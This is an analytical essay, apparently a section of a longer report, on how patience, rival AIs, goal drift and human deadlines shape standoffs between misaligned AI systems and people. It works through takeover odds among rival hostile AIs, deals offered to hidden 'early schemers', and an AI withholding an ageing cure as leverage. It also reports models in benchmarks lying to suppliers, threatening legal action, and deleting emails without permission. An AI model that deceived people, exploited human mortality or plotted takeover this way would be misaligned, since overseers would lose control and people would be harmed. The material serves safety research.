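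The gap is wider on some tests. For cyber capabilities, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while the British government's AI institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Raschka notes that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

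Even ten months is short compared with the decades in Yampolskiy's scenario. A released model's weights also stay the same unless someone trains the model further. The model can gain trust, access and better tools while it waits, but its rivals can gain these and also become more capable. A single model today therefore looks more like the second system in the table than the first. How much it loses by waiting depends on whether the newer models would oppose it.

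### Whether rivals have to fight

The P/N model treats rival systems as enemies. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, only one can have all of it. But even systems with wholly opposed goals can gain by dividing the resources instead of fighting over them. If a fight between two equally strong systems would destroy a fifth of all resources, each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, compared with 50% from an equal split.

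Some rivals may also side with people. *The polarity problem* compares a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned (having goals that fit human interests) with a large population in which 10% of systems are aligned, so people would have some powerful allies. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. The chances may not be independent if developers use similar methods, but a hostile system would still have to consider that new rivals might lower P as well as raise N.

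Rivals also differ in their chances of winning. An early system may have a head start over a later one that has fewer faults and more computing power. To allow for this, N can stand for an effective number of rivals, weighted by strength. Suppose each system's chance is proportional to its strength. A system facing three rivals half as strong as itself then has a 40% chance of winning, so N is 2.5. If the three rivals are twice as strong as it is, its chance is 14% and N is 7.

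The assumption that cooperation can't last is harder to judge. Suppose two hostile systems would each have a 50% chance of final victory if they built up strength together. If only one attacks, its chance is 51% and the victim's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Attacking is then better whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off. But this result depends on an advantage of one percentage point. If a surprise attack gave the attacker a 49% chance instead of 51%, neither would gain by breaking a truce that it expected the other to keep.

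AI systems might find it easier than people to keep such a truce if they could inspect each other's code and verify each other's intentions, but they would still need a way to enforce it. A slowly improving system also has reason to distrust a truce with a faster-improving one, because it will be in a weaker position when they divide the gains. If a coalition did hold, its members could pool their knowledge and perhaps raise P faster than new rivals appeared. Waiting would then be worthwhile again, and people would face a stronger opponent.

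The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which such systems do cooperate. Two hostile AIs merge some of their operations so that neither can easily defect. They put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They could gather more resources, but an American system with far more computing power would soon outgrow them, so they settle with it. They get three quarters of space, more than their strength justifies, because the other side fears the destruction of a war more than they do. A new AI designed by all three enforces the agreement.

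The scenario shows how fear of a faster rival could lead a system to bargain early rather than attack early. It is not evidence that this would happen, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the project finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

Competition could also restrain how AI systems treat people. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare but wants what people produce. If people can move to a rival, a system that takes too much will lose its source of income. If they can't leave, a patient system still has reason to take only part of their output, because people who keep nothing will produce less in future.

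But that second restraint weakens if the system expects a successor to displace it. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and carry on if the system takes half each year, but stop for good if it takes everything. Taking half is better for the system only if its discount factor for one year is above 0.5. A system that doesn't mind delay but has a 54% chance of removal each year, the rate estimated for Claude models, has a discount factor of 0.46, so it would take everything at once.

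### An offer to a system with little time left

A system that expects successors to overtake it could also trade its cooperation to people while they still value it. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, propose that people offer such deals. A schemer is an AI that hides its real aims and behaves well for strategic reasons. They call a schemer early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor.

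As with Carlsmith's GPT-6, a successor's takeover helps an early schemer only if the successor is willing to advance the schemer's aims. Developers can make shared aims less likely by changing how they train each generation. A selfish system gains nothing from a selfish successor, because each cares only about itself. The successor might reward past help, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. The early system could try to shape its successor's goals during training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even while working openly.

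People can offer a misaligned AI system a deal now. In the deal Stastny and colleagues describe, the system reveals that it is misaligned and helps make later systems safe. In return, the developers donate money to a foundation that represents its interests. Stastny and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with hypothetical probabilities for who ends up in control.

| Early system's choice | People | Early AIs | Later AIs |
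|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with people | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Works against them | 50% | 1% | 49% |

By cooperating, the system gives up a 1% chance of control and raises people's chance from 50% to 90%. Suppose people promise it a share of all future resources if they stay in control, and both sides care only about how much they can expect to get. The system should accept any share above about 1.1%, since a 90% chance of getting 1.1% gives it an expected share of about 1%. People could offer up to 44% and still expect more than they would without a deal. If they offered 5%, the system could expect 4.5% of the total instead of 1%, and people could expect 85.5% instead of 50%.

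These gains shrink if the system expects later AIs to want something similar. Waiting is then safer for it, and it has less reason to bargain with people. If it valued a later AI's victory half as much as its own, it would need a share of at least 23%. If the two had identical aims, it would need 44%, the most that people could offer, so there would be nothing to gain from a deal.

A risk-averse system would settle for much less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the early system valued resources in proportion to the square root of their amount, the smallest acceptable share would fall from 1.1% to about 0.012%.

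### Why the system might not believe the offer

Stastny and colleagues regard credibility as the central obstacle. An AI can't take anyone to court, because it isn't a legal person. Its developers control what it sees, sometimes train it on invented facts, and often test it in situations that only look real. The developers could offer payment to trick the AI into revealing itself, then retrain it and pay nothing.

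A higher offer can make up for some of this doubt. If the system thought there was only a 10% chance that people would keep their promise, the smallest share it should accept would rise from 1.1% to 11%. If it thought the chance was below about 2.5%, even 44%, the most that people could give, would not be enough. Stastny and colleagues point out that an extremely generous offer might also look less believable.

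An early schemer's declining importance adds to the problem. Once it has helped and newer systems have replaced it, people need nothing more from it and have less reason to give it what they promised. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which people make agreements with an AI whose power keeps growing, and the terms it accepts today may no longer bind it later.

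To reduce this risk, Stastny and colleagues suggest a foundation whose trustees have a legal duty to the AI, small deals now to build a record of keeping promises, and rules about when developers may lie to AIs. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. This works only if the system can wait to be paid. A low discount rate would therefore make a settlement easier to reach, although it would also help a system hold out in a standoff.

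### Later criticism

In 2025 comments on the proposal, one reader compared it to negotiating with terrorists. Stastny and colleagues replied that refusing to pay ransoms works because it discourages kidnapping, whereas here the AI is already misaligned and people are better off if it comes forward. Another reader expected only a short period in which AIs would be capable enough to make a deal but too weak to betray people, and thought a newer model might soon make a better offer. Others wanted to pay AIs earlier, to build trust and to suit systems that discount the future.

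A more basic objection is that a misaligned AI may not need a deal, because people will give it more and more power anyway as it becomes useful. If so, the 1% in the table is too low. Stastny and colleagues think the risk rises sharply once AIs can do all AI research themselves, so the proposal depends on making an offer before then.

Critics in 2026 also doubted that the gains were as large as the table suggests. A company can't promise a share of humanity's future, since it has no authority over it. Research help may take years to check, and if AI improves very quickly, a system that is easy to control might within a few months become too powerful to be swayed by payment. Smaller deals avoid some of these problems. A company could pay immediately for evidence of misalignment that it can verify on the spot, so neither side would have to trust a distant promise.

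Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a worry that offering an AI a bounty for proof of past scheming might give it a reason to scheme and keep the proof. Peter Salib, a law professor, also notes that an honest confession could leave the AI worse off, because its developers might then modify it or never release it.

The one experiment the article describes gives limited support to the idea that payment works. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to a task it disliked instead of deceiving its developers, and in some cases offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection directly to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The model may have wanted to be heard more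 than it wanted the money. The test also involved no successor that threatened to make the model obsolete.

### Replaceable agents and replaceable principals

A principal in a commercial negotiation usually benefits when a better agent becomes available. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. A firm whose negotiating agent stalls for no good reason can therefore switch to another, as the bicycle buyer could.

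The other side can also replace the firm. Suppose a supplier's agent holds out for a higher price while the buyer's agent looks elsewhere, with a 10% chance each day of finding an acceptable offer. The supplier then has a 41% chance of losing the sale within five days. If the buyer's agent can contact enough other suppliers to raise the daily chance to 30%, the chance of losing the sale within five days rises to 83%. The supplier's agent may cost only cents a day to run, but each day of waiting now carries a much larger risk of losing the customer.

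## Goal drift during a long wait

A long negotiation can also go wrong even if the supplier keeps its customer. Suppose the supplier told its agent to protect the profit margin. The buyer keeps stressing the value of a good relationship, and after a few weeks the agent is mainly trying to please the buyer. It then accepts a price that the supplier would have refused. This is goal drift, a gradual departure from the original aim that happens while the agent runs, without retraining.

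If the supplier had retrained the agent to value relationships, that would be goal modification. If the agent lowered its price because demand had collapsed, it would be changing its plan for a good reason while still pursuing the supplier's profit. If it accepted a bad price because it mixed up two quotes, that would be incompetence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. A coherent agent can revise its plan, but it doesn't silently start working towards a different goal.

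### What drift costs

If the agent that collects the payoff no longer wants what it wanted at the start, the original aim loses part of the payoff. Suppose a system would at first devote everything it gained to one aim, and that this aim loses 5% of its remaining weight each month. After t months, the original aim gets a fraction

0.95^t

of the payoff. That is 54% after one year, 29% after two, 5% after five and 0.2% after ten.

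This drift acts like a discount rate of about 62% a year, on top of the system's time preference and its risk of removal. If the system's chance of success doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 69%, drift alone cancels most of the benefit of waiting. Waiting would be a mistake if time preference and risk of removal together exceeded about 8% a year.

A system that expects its goals to drift has a reason to settle early, because an agreement can fix how the payoff will be used, for instance by assigning it to a foundation with a written purpose. A system that does not foresee drift has no such reason to hurry. If its goals change while it waits, the payoff will do less for the original goal, though the loss is smaller if the new goal overlaps with the old one.

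### Drift in a trading simulation

Researchers can measure drift only in a task where they know what the original goal requires. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. News articles and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of money going to stocks that suited the original goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

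When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, each representing three months, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. All the models drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. They were also worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones.

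Yampolskiy's patient AI would face a similar test when it had to turn from years of useful work back to its original aim.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, the models drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. Models may therefore drift because they copy their own earlier behaviour, rather than because the goal lies far back in the text. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, drift depends more on what a system does during a wait than on how long the wait lasts.

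### Taking over from a model that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. Their measure of drift in a given quarter is

0.5 − 0.5·(A − B)/T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. A model with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Because the measure covers only the current state, a model that corrects itself can return to 0.

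GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but the newer models showed little or no drift. They included GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. When the record included 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks.

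Such handovers would be common in a long wait. At the rate Anthropic retires its models, a ten-year wait would span about eight models, each continuing from its predecessor's records. One model's drift could then carry over to later models. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because Menon and colleagues chose a record in which the earlier model had drifted.

Some models had the opposite problem. When the experimenters rewrote the instructions after 15 steps to give the model the other goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. If a principal changes their mind during a negotiation, the agent may keep following the earlier instructions.

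Some of the measured drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal fully until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the model already held. The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, models had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

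### Long runs that collapse

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the earnings. A run took five to ten hours of real time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. However, every model had runs that went badly wrong.

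Many of these failures began when a model tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. The model only had to wait a little longer, but it took drastic action instead. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly convinced that a supplier had cheated it, threatened legal action and cut the notice it gave from 30 days to one second.

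These runs began with incompetence, since the model misunderstood a delivery date, and some ended with the model giving up its goal. Full memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

Cutting the daily fee to zero did not help either. In Backlund and Petersson's test, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

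Newer models rarely fail like this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, the best models keep working toward their goal at a steady rate all year, though with much less skill than a strong human player might show. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

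All three models tested in September also lied to suppliers. The lying may not have been drift, since Opus 5.5 was already inventing prices on day 6 of one run.

A model that recognises it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would in a real business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recalling the paper about the benchmark. The model suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that its trading partners were fake, and placed only small orders.

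### Instructions that disappear from the summary

An agent can also lose part of its goal when its history grows longer than the text its language model can read at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that when an agent reaches this limit, it replaces its history with a summary or a selection and works only from that, a process called compaction. If that text omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it.

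In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but wait for the user's instruction before acting. It obeyed until its history passed 100,000 tokens and was compacted. After that, it deleted emails without permission in 30% of sessions. A bicycle buyer who tells an agent to ask before agreeing to a price relies on the same kind of instruction.

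Instructions about what not to do are especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) traced 269 instructions through 44 real sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from the unfinished product what it was building, but not what the user had ruled out.

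After five compactions at these rates, the agent would keep 73% of its instructions about what to build but only 10% of those about what to leave alone. In practice the losses might slow down, because an instruction that survives one summary may be prominent enough to survive the next.

A summary can also introduce mistakes. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. The agent couldn't distinguish established facts from guesses made while summarising. An agent may also be unaware that information is missing, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that it has little reason to look for lost information unless something indicates what the summary left out.

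### Can an agent protect its goal?

The simplest protection against drift is to stop running, because a model's parameters don't change in storage. If the 5% monthly loss applies to a system that runs nonstop, and drift depends on running time, then the original aim of a system that ran only ten minutes a day would keep 96% of its weight after ten years. But pausing gives up the activity that was supposed to make the wait worthwhile.

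An agent could instead reload a saved statement of its goal. The bicycle buyer's agent could start each day by rereading its price limit and the instruction to ask first. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested a stricter version, in which ordinary code stored the agent's plan and presented it to the model. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store, but did so at essentially every step without it. The result comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level in either case.

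To continue a negotiation, an agent needs both its saved goal and a record of what each side has offered and promised. The experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest that this record can cause a model to drift from its goal even when the goal is still in its instructions. If a system has a hidden aim, its operators might also find any note it wrote to itself. An aim in the system's weights doesn't require a note, but retraining could still remove it. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in instructions, so their results may not apply to goals that a model acquired in training.

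A second system can also watch for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor trained to step in when an agent gets stuck on a subgoal. It raised scores on seven question-answering tests by an average of 6.7 points, with about one intervention per task. An untrained supervisor added 1.8 points and made a team of five agents perform worse. A company could use a trained supervisor for its negotiating agent, but a system hiding its aims would need a supervisor that knew those aims and kept them hidden too.

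The strongest reply is that newer models drift less, as both the trading simulation and Vending-Bench suggest. However, Menon and colleagues note that the difficulty of holding a goal over long periods currently limits the risk from deceptive AI, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

The tests are still very short compared with the waits in the patience argument. The trading simulation's 64 steps represent 16 years, but its text came to little more than 90,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. A system that operated nonstop for ten real years would run about 9,000 to 18,000 times as long as the original Vending-Bench tests.

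Small risks of drift that a short test would miss could matter over a long wait. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment ten times. A model with a 10% chance of drifting in each run would have a 35% chance of not drifting in any of the ten, but only a 12% chance of keeping its goal through a wait as long as twenty runs.

### Drift in human organisations

A government or company on the other side of a long standoff can drift too. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that socialist parties had come to treat their own organisation as an end rather than a means to social change. But a new aim is not always drift. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio and turned to birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had largely achieved the charity's original aim.

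Staff turnover gives organisations many chances to drift. If 10% of the remaining original members of a negotiating team leave each year, about 35% are left after ten years. The team's aim may change much less than its membership, because newcomers learn from colleagues, managers correct them, and owners or voters can replace the managers. But when a company replaces the model behind its negotiating agent, the whole negotiator changes at once. Unless the old model stays available, the new one can learn only from its instructions and the written record.

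## Human impatience: lifespans, elections and quarterly results

People and organisations in a standoff with an AI have reasons to hurry. Individuals die, elected leaders can lose office, and managers of listed companies have to report profits every three months. The patience argument depends on the assumption that these pressures make the human side give way sooner.

### What the risk of death adds

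Most people value money now well above money later, as the 27-question test described earlier showed. People usually discount larger sums at lower rates, but these rates can still be high. In the early 1990s, the US military let more than 65,000 people leaving the service choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. The lump sum was the better choice only for someone who discounted at more than 17% a year, yet most people took it. In 2001, the economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter estimated from these choices that personal discount rates ranged from 0 to over 30%.

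The risk of dying explains very little of this. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the yearly risk for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. It rises to very roughly 0.2% at 40, 1% at 60 and 5% at 80. The table shows how these risks would affect a rapid exchange of offers between a person and an ageless AI if both would otherwise discount at 5% a year.

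| Person's age | Yearly risk of death | Person's total discount rate | AI's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.07% | 5.07% | 50.3% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 51% |
| 60 | 1% | 6% | 55% |
| 80 | 5% | 10% | 67% |

Not ageing therefore gives an AI almost no advantage over a person of working age. A particular AI model may even be more likely to be retired in a given year than the person is to die. Anthropic's retirement dates imply a hazard rate of 0.77 a year for a Claude model, about 1,100 times a person's risk of death at 22 and 15 times the risk at 80. People who die also do not always lose what they were waiting for, since their heirs can take over a lawsuit or the sale of a house.

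Small yearly risks of death add up over decades. About one in five American 40-year-olds will die before 70, and most 60-year-olds will not reach 90. Many of the people who began a 30-year standoff would die before it ended.

### When delay costs lives

Mortality matters far more if the outcome people are waiting for could prevent deaths. In his paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, if they care only about those now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence with suitable goals could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

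His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below about 97%.

People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 the rate after it (1/1,400). If the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

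(1/r)·ln(p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

or zero if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people should wait 8.8 years and then accept a 32% risk. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting would make them too little safer to justify the deaths in the meantime.

The optimal wait depends heavily on age. With the same 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, the formula gives a wait of almost 15 years for someone with 60 years left to live, six months for someone with 20, and none for someone with 10. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch.

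Ordinary impatience can make people wait longer. In Bostrom's model, a discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait before launch from 8.8 years to about 15.3, because the extra centuries of life lie mostly in the distant future, whereas a failed launch would kill people immediately. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since people would want the improvement sooner.

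In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that earlier pauses are worth more in its main model. A one-month pause at the start raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12%, or by 29% if developers move their research computing power into safety work. A pause that starts after about 16 months of rapid progress has no benefit, because people would spend it living with an AI that is already dangerous. The paper accepts that late pauses could be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects.

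In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. He also thinks that most people would reject even a small chance of extinction in return for a much longer life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

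Concern for the future can change the result completely. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to

1,360/(1,400 + F)

This is 49% if F is 1,400 years, 12% if F is 10,000 and 1.3% if F is 100,000.

Bostrom's calculation is about when to launch an AI, but it also suggests how an AI could exploit human mortality in a standoff. An AI that could cure ageing, and withheld the cure until people gave it more freedom, would put far more pressure on them than one that simply outlived them. Old people would feel this pressure most, and people who cared most about what happened after their own deaths would feel it least.

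### Elections as deadlines

Elected leaders can lose office on a date known in advance, so they may neglect benefits that arrive after the next vote. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

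Elections also affect how leaders conduct wars. According to *War on the Ballot Review*, President Lyndon Johnson told his national security adviser in March 1964 that he had to win an election before there could be a decision on Vietnam. He escalated the war in 1965. Payne concludes in *Presidents, Politics, and Military Strategy* that elections lead presidents to delay unpopular decisions and weaken controversial ones.

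The pressure changes over a leader's term. *Bringing the boys back home* (Payne, 2021) draws on archives and interviews to examine how Barack Obama and Richard Nixon ended wars they had inherited. Obama had promised to withdraw US combat troops from Iraq within 16 months. In early 2009, with almost four years until the next election, he readily accepted a slower timetable his commanders preferred. In May 2011, he provisionally approved keeping 10,000 troops in Iraq after that year. As the 2012 campaign approached, he cut the number to 5,000 by August and to zero in October. The official explanation was that legal protections for the troops could not be got through Iraq's parliament, but several officials told Payne that the president's campaign promise had been decisive.

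Nixon at first wanted to win in Vietnam by escalating. In March 1971, after a failed invasion of Laos, he decided to withdraw instead. He and Henry Kissinger timed the withdrawal so that South Vietnam would not collapse before the November 1972 election. The coming election hastened Obama's withdrawal and slowed Nixon's, so an opponent can't assume that an election always makes a leader settle sooner. Both presidents decided in the third year of a four-year term, which suggests that the pressure begins well before election year.

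### When an election helps a leader refuse

An approaching election can weaken or strengthen a leader's bargaining position, depending on whether voters would punish a continued standoff or a concession. A leader might have a 50% chance of re-election if a standoff continues. If a concession would raise that chance to 60%, the other side can hold out for one as the vote approaches. If it would cut the chance to 35%, the leader has good reason to refuse, and the election makes that refusal more credible.

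Leaders who make public promises can suffer more political damage if they back down, which political scientists call an audience cost. An unelected ruler may find it easier to change course. *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars* considers whether authoritarian governments make concessions to rebels more readily because they are less accountable to the public. If so, the lack of elections would shorten some standoffs by making compromise less politically damaging.

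A coming change of leader can also put pressure on the other side in a negotiation. Iran held 52 American hostages through the 1980 election, which President Jimmy Carter lost, and signed an agreement to release them the day before Ronald Reagan took office. The long crisis hurt Carter, but the prospect of restarting negotiations with a new president may also have given Iran a reason to settle.

Suppose, as in Yampolskiy's scenario, that a hostile AI had taken control of part of an electricity grid and demanded concessions. Voters might blame the government both for blackouts and for surrender. The government could hold out as long as surrendering was less popular than holding out, but a few weeks without power could reverse that.

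### Democracies in long wars

The best-known evidence that democracies lose patience sooner than autocracies comes from wars between states. *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (Bennett and Stam, 1998) analysed such wars between 1816 and 1990. Democracies were more likely than autocracies to win in the short run, but after about 18 months autocracies had the advantage. From then on, democracies were much more likely to quit and more willing to accept a draw or a defeat.

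Public support for a war tends to fall as deaths accumulate, but impatience is not the only possible explanation. Democracies tend to start wars they expect to win quickly, so their long wars may mostly be ones that have already gone badly.

Nakao (2022), in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, builds this into a war of attrition in which neither side knows who is stronger. After each battle without a clear winner, the democracy has reason to think it is weaker than it thought. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that it is stronger, and that battles are indecisive 70% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it is not. After six indecisive battles, it should be 47% sure, and after twelve, 16%. It may then quit because its prospects look worse, even if it is as patient as its enemy.

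Nakao adds two mechanisms to the model. In one, soldiers fight less effectively as a war drags on. In the other, audience costs deter a leader from giving up early, and the democracy surrenders only after public support has faded. In that case, the democracy loses a long war partly because its leader held out for too long.

*Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall, 2010) challenged the related belief that democracies are especially bad at fighting rebels. Most earlier studies had looked only at democracies, with no autocracies for comparison. Democracies also tended to fight abroad as occupiers, in wars they had chosen, while most autocracies faced rebellions at home. When Lyall compared similar cases from 1800 to 2005, he found no relationship between democracy and the outcome or length of the war.

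This doesn't refute Bennett and Stam, who studied a different kind of war. But rebels often try to win by outlasting a stronger enemy, so if elections made governments generally impatient, the effect should have appeared in wars against them too. A government's patience may depend more on what it stands to lose than on how it came to power. A threat to human control of a country's infrastructure would resemble a rebellion at home more than a distant war of choice.

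### Quarterly results

Managers of listed companies face deadlines four times a year. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) describes a late-2003 survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the researchers had expected executives to adjust their accounts but found that they changed real business decisions instead. They might cut discretionary spending or postpone a project.

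The journal version, *The economic implications* (2005), gives their reasons. Among executives of listed companies, 86% thought that meeting earnings targets built credibility with investors, and 82% thought it supported the share price. About 77% cited the management team's reputation, but 40% cited bonuses. Many feared for their careers, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Only 39% of executives at private companies mentioned the share price, but 70% wanted to avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% of executives at listed companies. A company that isn't on the stock market can therefore still face short-term pressure from its lenders.

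Quarterly deadlines can weaken a negotiator. Ian Larkin (2014) studied a large software vendor whose salespeople earned higher commission rates as their sales for the quarter rose. They agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue. A buyer's AI agent that costs cents a day to run could easily wait for the last week of the quarter. It would be exploiting the salesperson's impatience, though, which the vendor could reduce by changing how it pays commission.

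The survey shows what executives say they would do, but not how much value they give up or whether investors penalise long-term plans. Later research is mixed. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was largest in industries where share prices reacted most strongly to earnings news. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with others that planned to but withdrew. Listing reduced the quality of the companies' own inventions and drove away some skilled inventors, but it also helped them hire new ones and buy technology from elsewhere.

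Steven Kaplan (2018) doubts that short-termism has done great damage overall. If American companies had neglected the future for decades, their profits should have suffered, but they were near record levels. Investors also pay high prices for companies that may not make money for years. Investors can therefore be patient about distant profits and still mark down a company's shares when it misses this quarter's target.

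### Founder control at Anthropic

Some founders try to protect long-term plans by keeping voting control. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but notes that it gives a small group great power over the company's AI.

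Even this arrangement depends on human lifespans and careers. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

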